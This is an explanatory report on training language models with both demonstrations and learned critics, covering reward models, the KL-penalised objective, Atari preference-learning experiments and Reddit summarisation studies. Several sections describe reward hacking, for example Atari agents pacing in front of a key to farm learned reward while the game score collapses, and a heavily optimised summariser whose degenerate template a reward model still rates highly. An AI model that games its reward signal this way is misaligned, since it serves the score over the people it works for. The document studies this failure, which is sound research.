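# When demonstration data and a learned critic disagree about the right output

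## Demonstrations, critics and what it means for them to disagree

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its first and longest training stage uses an enormous collection of documents. The model can then continue almost any text, but its continuations are not necessarily useful. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a model at this stage that is asked "What is the capital of France?" and might continue with the same question about Germany. Developers therefore train the model further, in a phase called post-training, which requires some source of information about which outputs are good.

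Developers mostly use demonstrations and learned critics to teach a model which outputs are right. A demonstration is an example output, written by a person or a stronger model, that the model in training learns to imitate. A learned critic is a second model whose scores or verdicts on outputs steer the first model's training. The model in training is called the policy, which here means a probability distribution over the outputs it could give to a prompt.

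InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built from GPT-3, was trained with the usual combination of demonstrations and a critic. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes three steps. Contractors, about 40 in all, wrote demonstrations for some 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. Contractors then ranked the models' outputs on 33,000 prompts, and a critic learned to predict the rankings. Finally, the policy answered 31,000 prompts that had no human answers, with the critic's score as the reward.

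Nothing in this recipe ensures that the demonstrations and the critic agree. The critic, trained on rankings of other answers, may score a contractor's answer below one the policy generated itself. Training then pushes the same weights toward different outputs. Which one prevails depends on some feature of the pipeline, often one that nobody chose for that purpose.

### The two signals

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the standard way to learn from demonstrations. It adjusts the policy so as to raise the probability of each demonstration, token by token. For a prompt $x$, a demonstration $y$ and a policy $\pi$, the quantity to minimise is

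$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi(y \mid x) = -\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of the US, the demonstration is "Washington, DC", and the policy gives its three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9. The whole answer then has probability 0.486 and the loss is 0.72. If training lifts the first token to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.32. The formula contains no term for quality. A wrong date in the demonstration pulls on the policy in just the way a right one does.

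The commonest critic is the reward model, which gives a prompt and an output a single number $r$. People rarely supply such numbers directly. They compare two outputs and pick one, and the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of choice, links the picks to scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the predicted chance that a person picks A is $\sigma(1)$, or 73%. The chance rises to 88% if the gap is two points and falls to 50% if the scores are equal. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$ over the collected comparisons, where $r_c$ is the score of the chosen output and $r_r$ is the score of the rejected one.

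The formula uses only differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues fixed it by shifting all scores until the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero. A positive score is therefore higher than the average demonstration's score, but not necessarily higher than the score of the demonstration for the same prompt. Each comparison is between two answers to the same prompt, so a reward model could add five points to every answer about sleep and none to answers about tax without changing its loss. This means its scores can be reliably compared only between answers to the same prompt.

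Demonstrations and critics provide different information. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The demonstration is a polite apology with a new deadline, complete down to the wording, so a policy can copy it. But it doesn't show whether the politeness, the explanation or the deadline made it good, or how bad the alternatives would be. The preference data adds a rejected answer, which tells the student to say they were busy and that professors have to deal with it. From many such pairs, a critic can learn to score rude answers lower, including answers that nobody has written yet. The critic can't write the apology itself and can only score one that the policy produces.

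As Lambert notes, people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, and demonstrations are typically more expensive to collect than comparisons. But a comparison provides weaker evidence, since the chosen answer is only better than its rivals, and all of them may be wrong.

### Reward models, judges and verifiers

A second kind of critic, the judge, is a language model that developers prompt or train to grade or compare outputs in words or scores, without needing a numerical output layer. Lambert reproduces a well-known judge prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. Its instructions are to act impartially, to weigh helpfulness, accuracy and depth among other things, to ignore the answers' length and order, and to finish by choosing answer A, answer B or a tie. A judge may not follow the instruction to ignore length. Developers can change a judge's criteria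 by editing the prompt, whereas a reward model's criteria are implicit in its training comparisons.

A verifier is a fixed check, such as a comparison with a known answer or a run of unit tests. If the policy is asked for the sum of the primes below 20, it writes out its working, a short program extracts the final number, and the reward is 1 if that number is 77. Some verifiers use finer scales. Zeng and colleagues describe one that gives 2 points for a matching answer, −1.5 for a mismatch and −2 for an answer the program cannot read, and separately adds or subtracts a point for format. A verifier can be wrong, since tests can miss a bug, but it does not count as a learned critic because its errors do not come from training data. It can still contradict a demonstrator, as when a stronger model's token probabilities favour a solution that fails the tests.

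The technical literature uses "verifier" and "critic" loosely. Early work on school mathematics used "verifier" for trained models that predict whether a solution is correct, which are learned critics in this report's sense. In PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used to train InstructGPT, the "critic" is a different kind of model, a network that estimates how much reward is still to come.

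### Measuring how far a policy has moved

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution $P$ lies from another, $Q$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P(i) \log \frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}.$$

Suppose a policy can answer a question either briefly or at length. After SFT, it gives each kind of answer half the time, as the demonstrators did. Training against a critic then raises the share of long answers to 90%. The KL divergence of the new policy from the old is $0.9 \log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 \log(0.1/0.5)$, or about 0.37 with natural logarithms, compared with zero if the two distributions were identical.

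The order of the two distributions matters. Swapping old and new changes the figure to 0.51. If the policy stops producing short answers completely, the original figure rises only to 0.69, while the swapped one becomes infinite.

That asymmetry directly affects how conflicts turn out. Minimising the SFT loss amounts to minimising the divergence of the demonstrators' distribution from the policy's, so the loss grows without bound as the policy's probability of producing anything the demonstrators write approaches zero. When developers train against a critic, they usually add a penalty on the divergence in the other direction, of the policy's distribution from the SFT model's. Ouyang and colleagues added such a penalty at every token. It penalises the policy heavily for writing what the SFT model would almost never write, and much less for dropping one of the SFT model's habits.

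### When the two disagree

A demonstration $y^*$ and a critic disagree about a prompt $x$ when the critic scores $y^*$ below another output $y'$ that the policy can produce, so that $r(x, y') > r(x, y^*)$, where $r$ is the critic's score. If the critic is a judge that compares two outputs, they disagree when the judge picks $y'$. This includes cases where the demonstration contains something the critic penalises and the policy can write a version without it.

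Lambert contrasts two answers to a question about sleeping better. The short answer is a single sentence that advises keeping a regular bedtime, avoiding late caffeine and making the bedroom quiet and dark. The long answer has a heading, numbered steps for tonight, a list of daily habits, a rule of thumb and a suggestion to see a clinician if the trouble persists. Suppose a contractor wrote the short answer as a demonstration, the policy produced the long one, and a reward model scores them 0.4 and 1.8. The reward model then predicts an 80% chance that a person would pick the long answer. SFT on the demonstration would make the short answer more likely, while training against the reward model would favour the long one.

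A statement that the critic "preferred" the model's output to a demonstration needs to include how often the model's samples outscore the demonstration and by how much. A policy gives some small probability to almost any string, so for nearly every demonstration, enough sampling will turn up an output that scores higher. A demonstration that scores below three samples out of four is in a different position from one that scores below only the best of ten thousand.

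Disagreement of this kind can also be systematic. *StoryAlign* (2026) tested reward models on pairs of stories and found them much less accurate when a human wrote the better story and a language model wrote the worse one. However, a critic that marks down human work is not necessarily wrong. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), 19 annotators working across nine languages could usually tell human text from machine text, but they did not always prefer the human version, particularly when they could not clearly identify its source.

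### Five causes

The demonstration may be faulty. Contractors get tired, and some get facts wrong. Expert demonstrations are often imperfect, according to the textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), and a learner that imitates them perfectly also copies their flaws.

The critic may also be at fault. When *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) isolated surface features of answers experimentally, reward models and judges favoured structured responses 89.5% of the time and verbose ones 60.1% of the time. People like some structure too, so those figures alone don't show that the critic is wrong. The rate of miscalibration against human preferences is stronger evidence, since it passed 50% for vague answers and for answers heavy with jargon. *RewardExplainer* (2026) prompts a language model for features that might explain a reward model's preference, whether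 real improvements such as better coverage or shortcuts such as length and confident tone. Each feature has to be one that a small edit could add or remove. The prompt covers only why the reward model prefers an answer, not which answer is better. Such edits could still give a clue in the sleep example. If the long answer lost its lead once someone deleted the headings, the reward model was favouring layout. If it kept its lead, the headings were not the reason, though length still might be.

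Third, the demonstrations and the critic may apply different criteria. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first during training but asked contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A demonstration written to the first standard could rank below a refusal under the second, even if neither the demonstrator nor the evaluator made a mistake.

Sometimes several answers are right. Human preferences come in degrees, as the title of *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) suggests, and the InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons. Pooling people's choices can even produce a cycle. Zeng and colleagues construct an example with three people, each with a consistent ranking of three answers, in which a two-to-one majority prefers the first answer to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. No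 single score per answer can reproduce all three majorities, so a reward model trained on these preferences must get at least one of them wrong.

Finally, the demonstration may be right but beyond what the learner can do. This cause fits the definition less neatly, because the critic may score the demonstration highly and only mark down the learner's failed attempts to copy it, ranking them below the learner's own plainer answers. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) found that small models tend to learn better from the worked reasoning of small teachers than from that of large ones, and conjectured that this is because small models know too little of the subject. *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers* (2026) draws eight answers per problem from both student and teacher, and records a "knowledge gap" where the student never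 succeeds and the teacher sometimes does. This test can mislabel problems that the student is able to solve, since a student that solves a problem one time in ten will fail all eight attempts 43% of the time.

### How a pipeline settles the matter

The order of training stages settles most disagreements by default. When the model is trained on demonstrations first and with the critic second, as with InstructGPT, the critic has the final influence, and the anchor limits how far it can move the model. Ouyang and colleagues also used the critic earlier, to choose the SFT model. Their SFT models began to overfit after one pass through the demonstrations, predicting unseen demonstrations less well, but further passes raised both the reward model's score and human ratings. They trained for 16 passes and selected the final SFT model by its reward model score.

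Weighting uses both signals at once. On mathematics problems, *Beyond Two-Stage Training* (2025) compared reinforcement learning alone, SFT followed by reinforcement learning, and a fixed-weight mixture of SFT and reinforcement learning. In the two-stage version, the early advantage from the demonstrations shrank as training continued. The weight can also vary by prompt. In *SuperRL* (2025), the policy makes several attempts at a prompt and imitates the demonstration only if all of them earn zero reward.

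Filtering uses the reward to choose which demonstrations the policy is trained on. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes ranking expert demonstrations by the reward they earn, then dropping the low-reward ones or giving the high-reward ones more weight. In rewriting, a person or a model keeps the prompt but removes what the critic penalised from the answer, and the policy imitates the revised version.

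The remaining option is to ask a person. Lambert estimates that a human preference judgement costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while one from a language model costs less than a cent. Some pipelines therefore send people only the difficult comparisons, though someone still has to decide which comparisons are difficult.

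## Atari games: a test where the true score shows which source was right

When a reward model scores a contractor's answer below a language model's, there is usually no independent measure of whether the reward model or the contractor is wrong. In Atari games, the score provides that measure. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained game-playing agents on an expert's demonstrations and on a reward model's output. They blacked out the score on the screen so that the agents could not learn from it, then used the score to grade the agents.

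### The training protocol

The experiment covered nine games. An expert game tester had played each of them between three and nine times, which gave roughly 10,000 to 75,000 recorded moves per game. Training then went through five steps:

1. The agent learns to imitate the demonstrations.
2. The agent plays, and an annotator compares pairs of clips from its play. Each clip lasts 25 steps, about 1.7 seconds. The annotator picks the better clip, calls the two equal, or discards the pair as impossible to compare.
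3. A reward model learns to predict these choices. It gives each moment of play a number, adds up the 25 numbers in a clip, and puts the difference between two clips' totals through the Bradley-Terry formula.
4. The agent trains on the demonstrations a second time, now with rewards from the reward model.
5. The agent plays 100,000 steps for the reward model's rewards, the annotator compares some of the new clips, and the reward model trains on the enlarged collection. This step repeats 500 times, for 50 million steps in all.

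The full schedule used 6,800 comparisons, 500 of them before the main loop, and the smallest used 1,133. In most runs, a program compared the clips by their true score, so any errors in the reward model didn't come from bad labels. Human contractors labelled the clips in a smaller set of runs.

### How the margin loss works against the reward model

The agents used Q-learning, in which a network estimates a value $Q(s,a)$, the future reward to expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. The agent then nearly always takes the action with the highest value. Ibarz and colleagues used a version by Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, which adds a large-margin loss on the demonstrations:

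$$J_E(Q) = \max_{a}\big[Q(s,a) + \ell(a_E,a)\big] - Q(s,a_E).$$

Here $a_E$ is the demonstrator's action, and $\ell$ is zero for that action and a fixed margin for every other one. Ibarz and colleagues set the margin to 1. The loss reaches zero only when the value of the demonstrator's action exceeds the value of every other action by at least the margin.

A demonstration shows one action per situation, so the data doesn't determine the values of the others. The network may give an untried action an absurdly high value, and Q-learning would spread that error to earlier situations. Hester and colleagues explain that the margin term keeps the values of untried actions down to a reasonable level.

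But the margin loss pushes an alternative down just as hard when the agent has tried it and found it better. Suppose that in Enduro, a racing game, the demonstrator brakes behind a car it could safely overtake. Q-learning on the learned reward alone would value braking at 2.0 and overtaking at 2.3. The margin loss for those values is $2.3 + 1 - 2.0 = 1.3$. If the Q-learning term penalises the squared distance from 2.0 and 2.3, and both terms have equal weight, the total loss is smallest when braking has a value of 2.5 and overtaking 1.8, so the agent brakes. In this simplified case, the margin loss moves the difference by 1 in the demonstrator's favour, so the agent overtakes only if the learned reward alone would value overtaking more than 1 above braking. That is a large gap, since Ibarz and colleagues scaled the learned reward to a standard deviation of 0.05, a twentieth of the margin.

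The pressure also lasts until the end of training. The agent's new moves replace its oldest ones in a buffer of limited size, but the demonstrations stay there permanently, and the algorithm samples them with extra priority. In InstructGPT's final stage, the demonstrations had only an indirect influence, through the anchor. When Ibarz and colleagues tried phasing out the margin loss during training, scores rose in Enduro and fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two games where the agent depends on the demonstrations.

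Hester and colleagues' agents beat the best demonstration in 14 of 42 games, even though they were trained with a margin loss. Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017) warned in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* that this loss can make it impossible to improve on the demonstrator, which is too strong as a general rule. They trained a simulated robot arm to imitate the demonstrator only where the learned value function gave the demonstrator's action a higher value than the policy's. This filter settles each disagreement in favour of the learned values, which in their case came from a true reward. With a learned reward, it would also pass on the reward model's mistakes.

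### Enduro, Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge

The table shows average scores in three games with very different results. The middle columns come from Hester and colleagues, who trained their agents on the true score. The last column comes from Ibarz and colleagues' full schedule, which includes some automatic labels, described below.

| Game | Demonstrator | Imitation only | True score, no demonstrations | True score and demonstrations | Learned reward and demonstrations |
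|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 641 | 135 | 2,200 | 1,930 | 1,200 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 43,048 | 154 | 42,457 | 52,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 576 | 0.1 | 4,638 | 3,000 |

In Enduro, the expert was weak and the demonstrations lowered the agents' scores. Agents that learned from preferences alone scored about 1,600, compared with 1,200 for those that also had demonstrations and automatic labels. The reward model can't fully explain the drop, because demonstrations also lowered the scores of agents trained on the true reward. But a weak expert doesn't always hold agents back. In Pong, the expert lost by eight points on average, while agents with a learned reward won by about 19 with or without demonstrations.

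In Private Eye, a detective game, the reward model was by contrast the source at fault, because it had too little evidence to learn from. Adding preference feedback to the demonstrations made performance much worse than imitation alone, unless the automatic labels were also included. The annotating program made no mistakes, but its comparisons carried little information. Rewards in this game are rare, so a large share of clip pairs contained none and were labelled "equal". Rewards also vary enormously in size, which comparisons can't express, so a clip worth 100 points and a clip worth 11 get the same label when compared with a clip worth 10.

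In Montezuma's Revenge, preferences alone produced no progress. An agent has to make a long run of correct moves before it earns its first points, and random play almost never gets there, so the annotator has nothing to choose between. A perfect critic would have helped little, since even an agent trained on the true score without demonstrations scored no more than 0.1. The demonstrations helped by leading the agent to good play, which had been missing from the critic's training data. This is therefore not a case where the two sources disagreed and the demonstrator was right.

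Ibarz and colleagues' paper gives different counts of the games in which the combination beat imitation. The abstract gives seven out of nine. The results section gives eight, all except Private Eye, and adds that the advantage held in every condition in six games. The discussion gives seven again, but for runs with only about 1,000 comparisons. The counts are compatible if eight refers to the more favourable conditions and the abstract's seven to the runs with few comparisons, though the paper doesn't say so. Imitation is a low standard in any case. Hester and colleagues' imitating agents scored below the demonstrator in every game, and Ibarz and colleagues' agents clearly surpassed the human expert only in Pong and Enduro.

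### Automatic labels that prefer the demonstration

Ibarz and colleagues assume that people make 750 comparisons per hour, so the full schedule takes about nine hours, while the Private Eye demonstrations amount to 12 minutes of play. They therefore tried to get more out of the demonstrations by using them to train the critic as well. They matched each clip in the initial 500 pairs with a random demonstration clip and automatically labeled the demonstration as better, which added 1,000 labels without further human comparisons.

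The margin loss acts only on the agent, whereas automatic labels train the critic to favor the demonstrator's play from the start. The labels raised scores in Private Eye, Hero and Montezuma's Revenge, all games that are hard to explore. They assume that the demonstrator plays better than the agent, which is safe in these games because the early agent plays far worse than the expert. Developers have since trained critics for language models on the same assumption.

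In Breakout, the labels hurt performance. The best strategy is to tunnel through the side of the wall and let the ball bounce around behind it, but the expert never did this. The expert averaged 38 points, while agents trained without demonstrations reached about 100. In most of the other games, the labels made no significant difference.

### What happened when the reward model was frozen

Ibarz and colleagues also took the reward model from the best full-schedule run of each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game, and did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, even though it had a finished reward model from its first step. In those three games, the total reward from the reward model kept rising while the game score collapsed. The agent had found behaviour that the reward model scored highly and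 the game did not, which is known as reward hacking.

The loopholes arose partly because the learned reward came at the wrong times. It matched the true reward fairly well over 1,000 steps but less well over 25. For example, if a reward model gives some reward for approaching a key as well as for taking it, an agent can collect reward forever by walking back and forth in front of the key. When the reward model keeps learning, clips of this behaviour soon reach the annotator, who marks them down. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent hacking only with frozen reward models, though scores sometimes dipped temporarily during ordinary training too, especially when labels were noisy.

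McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) followed up this test in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* and offered another reason for the failures. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, they varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of comparisons. With more training the original agent did better, but new agents trained on the frozen reward model did worse. Most of the comparisons then showed good running, and they suspect that the model had learned too little about the clumsy behaviour every new agent starts with. If so, an agent's success when trained alongside its critic is weak evidence that the critic is right in general.

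For language models, updating the critic helps less than the Atari result suggests. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found in simulations that retraining the reward model reduced overoptimisation, but the gains began to level off after three rounds and some overoptimisation always remained. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) found in tests on counselling and creative writing that retraining the reward model on exploits already discovered did not prevent hacking. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), warns that a critic and a policy that adapt to each other can converge on the same shortcuts unless new human preference data keeps coming in.

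### Errors by the human annotators

The contractors' labels gave better results than the program's only in Beamrider, and clearly worse results in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Part of the reason was carelessness, since the contractors mislabelled between 5% and 10% of pairs. Ibarz and colleagues tested the effect of such mistakes by adding random errors to the program's labels. At those rates, results got much worse only in Montezuma's Revenge.

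In other games, the contractors' consistent labelling habits did more damage. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by losing the ball and making an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down clips in which the character died, which the game score does not penalise, and the agent became passive. To encourage exploration, they also favoured clips where the agent seemed to be heading somewhere promising, but this created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless movements.

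The contractors' dislike of deaths reflected a different criterion from the score. It counted as an error only because the experiment's designers had chosen the score as the standard.

### Later work on learning from both signals

Later researchers have mostly found that the two signals work better together. *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (2024) presents a method that learns one reward from both. In tests on language models and simulated robots, it beat the usual sequence of SFT, reward model and reinforcement learning. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, extended the automatic labels by ranking demonstrations above everything the agent did throughout training. Their method outperformed training on demonstrations first and preferences second in all four of their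 test environments. But their demonstrations came from agents trained on the true reward, so the experiment was very unlikely to reproduce the Breakout failure.

The benefit depends heavily on the demonstrator. Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025), in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used demonstrations to mark out a region around the imitating policy and let preferences choose only within it. They proved that more demonstrations reduce regret, the reward lost by not playing optimally from the start, but the proof assumes an optimal expert. In a small grid world, 1,000 clean demonstrations cut the candidate policies to 8% of the original set. Replacing a fifth of the expert's actions with random ones left 95%. However, drawing the region too tightly could exclude the best policy.

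In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) tested which source does the most harm when it is less reliable than assumed. They learned a single reward from simulated demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and emergency stops, then corrupted one source at a time. In two grid worlds, the system kept at least 90% of its performance when comparisons, ratings or stops were corrupted, but only 38% in one and 50% in the other when demonstrations were. The corrupted demonstrations came from a demonstrator that was noisier than assumed, so the system gave them too much weight, as the fixed margin did in Enduro.

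## Reddit summaries: a reward model ranks the reference answers below the model's own

Summaries of Reddit posts have no objective score, so when a reward model ranks a demonstrator's summary below another one, somebody has to read both and choose. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, paid people to do this on a large scale. InstructGPT adopted most of their method two years later. The paper's models are tiny by current standards, but it shows people agreeing with the reward model at first, and then with the demonstrators once the models had been optimized too heavily for the reward model's score.

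### How the posters' own summaries lost

Many Reddit users end a long post with a "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), a summary of a sentence or two. Stiennon and colleagues used these summaries as demonstrations. They kept 123,169 of about three million posts, all with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. More than half came from a single forum about relationships. They first trained models built like GPT-3 to imitate the summaries through SFT.

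Labellers then compared 64,832 pairs of summaries, with both summaries in a pair describing the same post. In about 44% of the pairs, one summary was the poster's own and the other came from a model. The reward model was therefore trained directly on how people ranked the demonstrations. InstructGPT's reward model was trained on rankings of model outputs, so its score for a contractor's demonstration was more of an extrapolation.

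A feedback model with 1.3 billion parameters was trained by reinforcement learning against the reward model, and people preferred its summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only been trained to imitate the posters, the figure was 43%. On a seven-point scale, labellers gave the top mark to 45% of the summaries from a 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model, 23% of the posters' summaries, and 20% of those from an imitating model of the same size. The feedback models improved most in coverage, which is how much of the post's important information the summary contained.

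Longer summaries cover more, and the feedback models wrote longer ones. To control for length, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted people's choices from each summary's source and the ratio of the two lengths, then set the lengths equal. The 6.7-billion model's advantage shrank by about five percentage points, but people would still have preferred its summaries to the reference summaries about 65% of the time. The reward model also overrated length. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the new version higher only about two times in three, whereas other people preferred it about three times in four.

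### Why the demonstrations were beatable

The SFT loss doesn't measure quality, so the policy learns as much from careless posters as from careful ones. Suppose three in ten posters write vague summaries. A policy that fits the data perfectly will then write a vague summary three times in ten. If the critic only reduces that rate to one in twenty, the policy will beat the average poster, even though some poster could have written each of its summaries.

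In one published example, an 18-year-old has been on a few dates with a girl and isn't sure where he stands. His own summary called the feelings "obviously mutual", although his post says she turned her cheek when he tried to kiss her. A labeller gave his summary 4 out of 7 for accuracy and gave both feedback models' summaries 7. But for a post about a forgotten work schedule, the poster's own summary scored 6 overall and the feedback models' summaries scored 5.

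The posters were writing for people who had the full post in front of them, while the labellers judged how well each summary would inform someone who could read nothing else. A summary that served the posters' readers well could therefore still be rated poorly, so carelessness is probably not the whole explanation.

A test on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail shows this more clearly. The reference summaries were the "highlights" from the news sites, and labellers preferred the first three sentences of the article, by 6.23 to 5.54 on the seven-point scale. Correcting for length narrowed the gap to 5.68 against 5.54. A model that imitated the highlights perfectly would therefore do no better than a program that copies those three sentences. Stiennon and colleagues examined 20 cases where labellers strongly favoured the opening sentences. In 13 of them the highlights left out a key point,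 often because the editors assumed that readers had seen the headline. In 10, the highlights contained information missing from the article.

These results don't show that comparisons are a better use of money than demonstrations. Reddit posters wrote the reference summaries casually and for free, whereas the comparisons took thousands of hours from labellers whom the researchers had trained, monitored and sometimes fired. Stiennon and colleagues say that a fair test would have spent similar effort on high-quality demonstrations, and that they couldn't afford one.

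InstructGPT's demonstrations came from screened and paid contractors, so they were harder to improve on with a learned critic. Ouyang and colleagues report that people still preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of the largest SFT model about 73% of the time. But the SFT model was imitating the contractors, and an imitator can be worse than the people it copies, as the Reddit results showed.

### The formula for the compromise

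Neither project let the critic decide alone. Both trained the policy $\pi$ to maximise the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the SFT model:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{SFT}}\big).$$

The coefficient $\beta$ is the price of movement: how many points of reward the policy must gain to justify one more unit of divergence. (With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.)

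This objective has an exact solution. Define a new distribution by multiplying the SFT model's probability for each output by a factor that grows with the reward,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{SFT}}) + \beta \log Z$. Putting this into the objective cancels the SFT terms and leaves

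$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and equals zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

For two competing outputs, a demonstration $y$ and a rival $y'$, $Z$ drops out:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y')}{\pi^*(y)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y')}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y)} \cdot e^{(r(y')-r(y))/\beta}.$$

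The SFT model sets the starting odds, and the reward model's scores multiply them. Suppose the SFT model gives the demonstrator's answer with probability 0.9 and a rival with probability 0.1, and the reward model scores them 0 and 2. The rival's odds start at 1 to 9 and are multiplied by $e^{2/\beta}$.

| $\beta$ | Critic's multiplier | Rival's final share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 1 | 7.4 | 45% |
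| 0.91 | 9 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 86% |
| 0.05 | $2.4 \times 10^{17}$ | almost 100% |

The two answers tie when the multiplier is exactly 9, which happens at $\beta = 2/\ln 9$, or about 0.91. Every row has the same demonstration and the same critic score for it, so the penalty on movement, $\beta$, alone determines which answer the trained model usually gives.

Stiennon and colleagues, and later Ouyang and colleagues, shifted the reward so that the demonstrations' average score was zero. This does not protect the demonstrations, because adding a constant to every reward multiplies every weight by the same factor, and dividing by $Z$ cancels that factor.

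In their two main runs, Stiennon and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05, the value in the last row. The two-answer example exaggerates the critic's influence at that value, because the probability of a whole summary is a product of dozens of token probabilities, and two reasonable summaries can easily differ in probability by a factor of many thousands. Training also stops before the policy reaches the optimum. The smaller model ended up 18 nats from its SFT model and the larger one 14. A policy would also be 18 nats away if it always gave one particular answer that the SFT model gives once in 66 million tries. The distance was sensitive to $\beta$. In three runs against one earlier reward model, values of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 led to distances of 3.8, 9.4 and 19 nats.

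The penalty favors whatever the SFT model is likely to write, regardless of quality, and that may not include the best demonstrations. If one poster in a thousand wrote brilliant summaries in an unusual style, the SFT model would seldom produce that style, so the penalty would discourage it.

The KL penalty also did not preserve everything the model had learned before. Training InstructGPT against the critic lowered its scores on several public benchmarks, including ones for reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues largely reversed these losses by mixing in updates that raised the probability of ordinary pretraining text, and people liked the model's outputs about as much as before.

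### What happened when training went further

Stiennon and colleagues also trained policies with different penalties against an earlier version of the reward model, and asked labellers to compare each policy's summaries with the posters' own. The summaries improved with light optimisation, but people liked them less and less as optimisation increased further, contrary to the reward model's predictions. Eventually the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with human preferences.

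The most extreme policy, about 250 nats from the SFT model, wrote in a distinctive style. One poster had written that he was 28, lived in San Jose and wanted to learn gymnastics. The policy's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" and ended with a plea for help. Its summaries of other posts, including one about a broken fridge and one about a girlfriend who seemed unfaithful, used much the same template and repeated the misspelling. The summaries still conveyed the gist of the posts, which may be part of why the reward model scored them well.

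So the posters' summaries did worse than those of a moderately optimised policy but better than those of a heavily optimised one. The reward model had learned from a fairly narrow range of summaries, which included nothing like the gymnastics one. Its ranking was useful evidence against the demonstrations within that range, but training had moved the heavily optimised policy outside it, where the score meant little.

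Deferring to the demonstrations doesn't solve the problem either. ROUGE, an automatic measure, scores a summary by the words it shares with the reference, so the reference always ranks first. When Stiennon and colleagues selected summaries by ROUGE, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they selected by the reward model. ROUGE's rankings matched labellers' preferences about 57% of the time on summaries from the imitating models, but only about 50%, the rate expected by chance, on summaries from the feedback models. The reward model's rankings matched 62% of the time on the feedback models' summaries.

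### How far a policy can safely go

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the rise and fall in detail. Human labels would have cost too much, so they let a large reward model from the InstructGPT project stand in for people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs. Smaller "proxy" reward models learned from most of those labels, policies trained against the proxies, and the gold model graded the results. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the SFT model, the gold reward under reinforcement learning followed

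$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the proxy. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b-1}$, and the whole gain is gone at $d = e^{a/b}$. The second distance is $e$ times the first, or about 7.4 times as many nats, for any $a$ and $b$. If quality peaks at 20 nats, it is back where it started by about 150.

Larger proxies declined more slowly. More comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 hardly beat chance. A larger policy gained less from training but peaked at almost the same distance.

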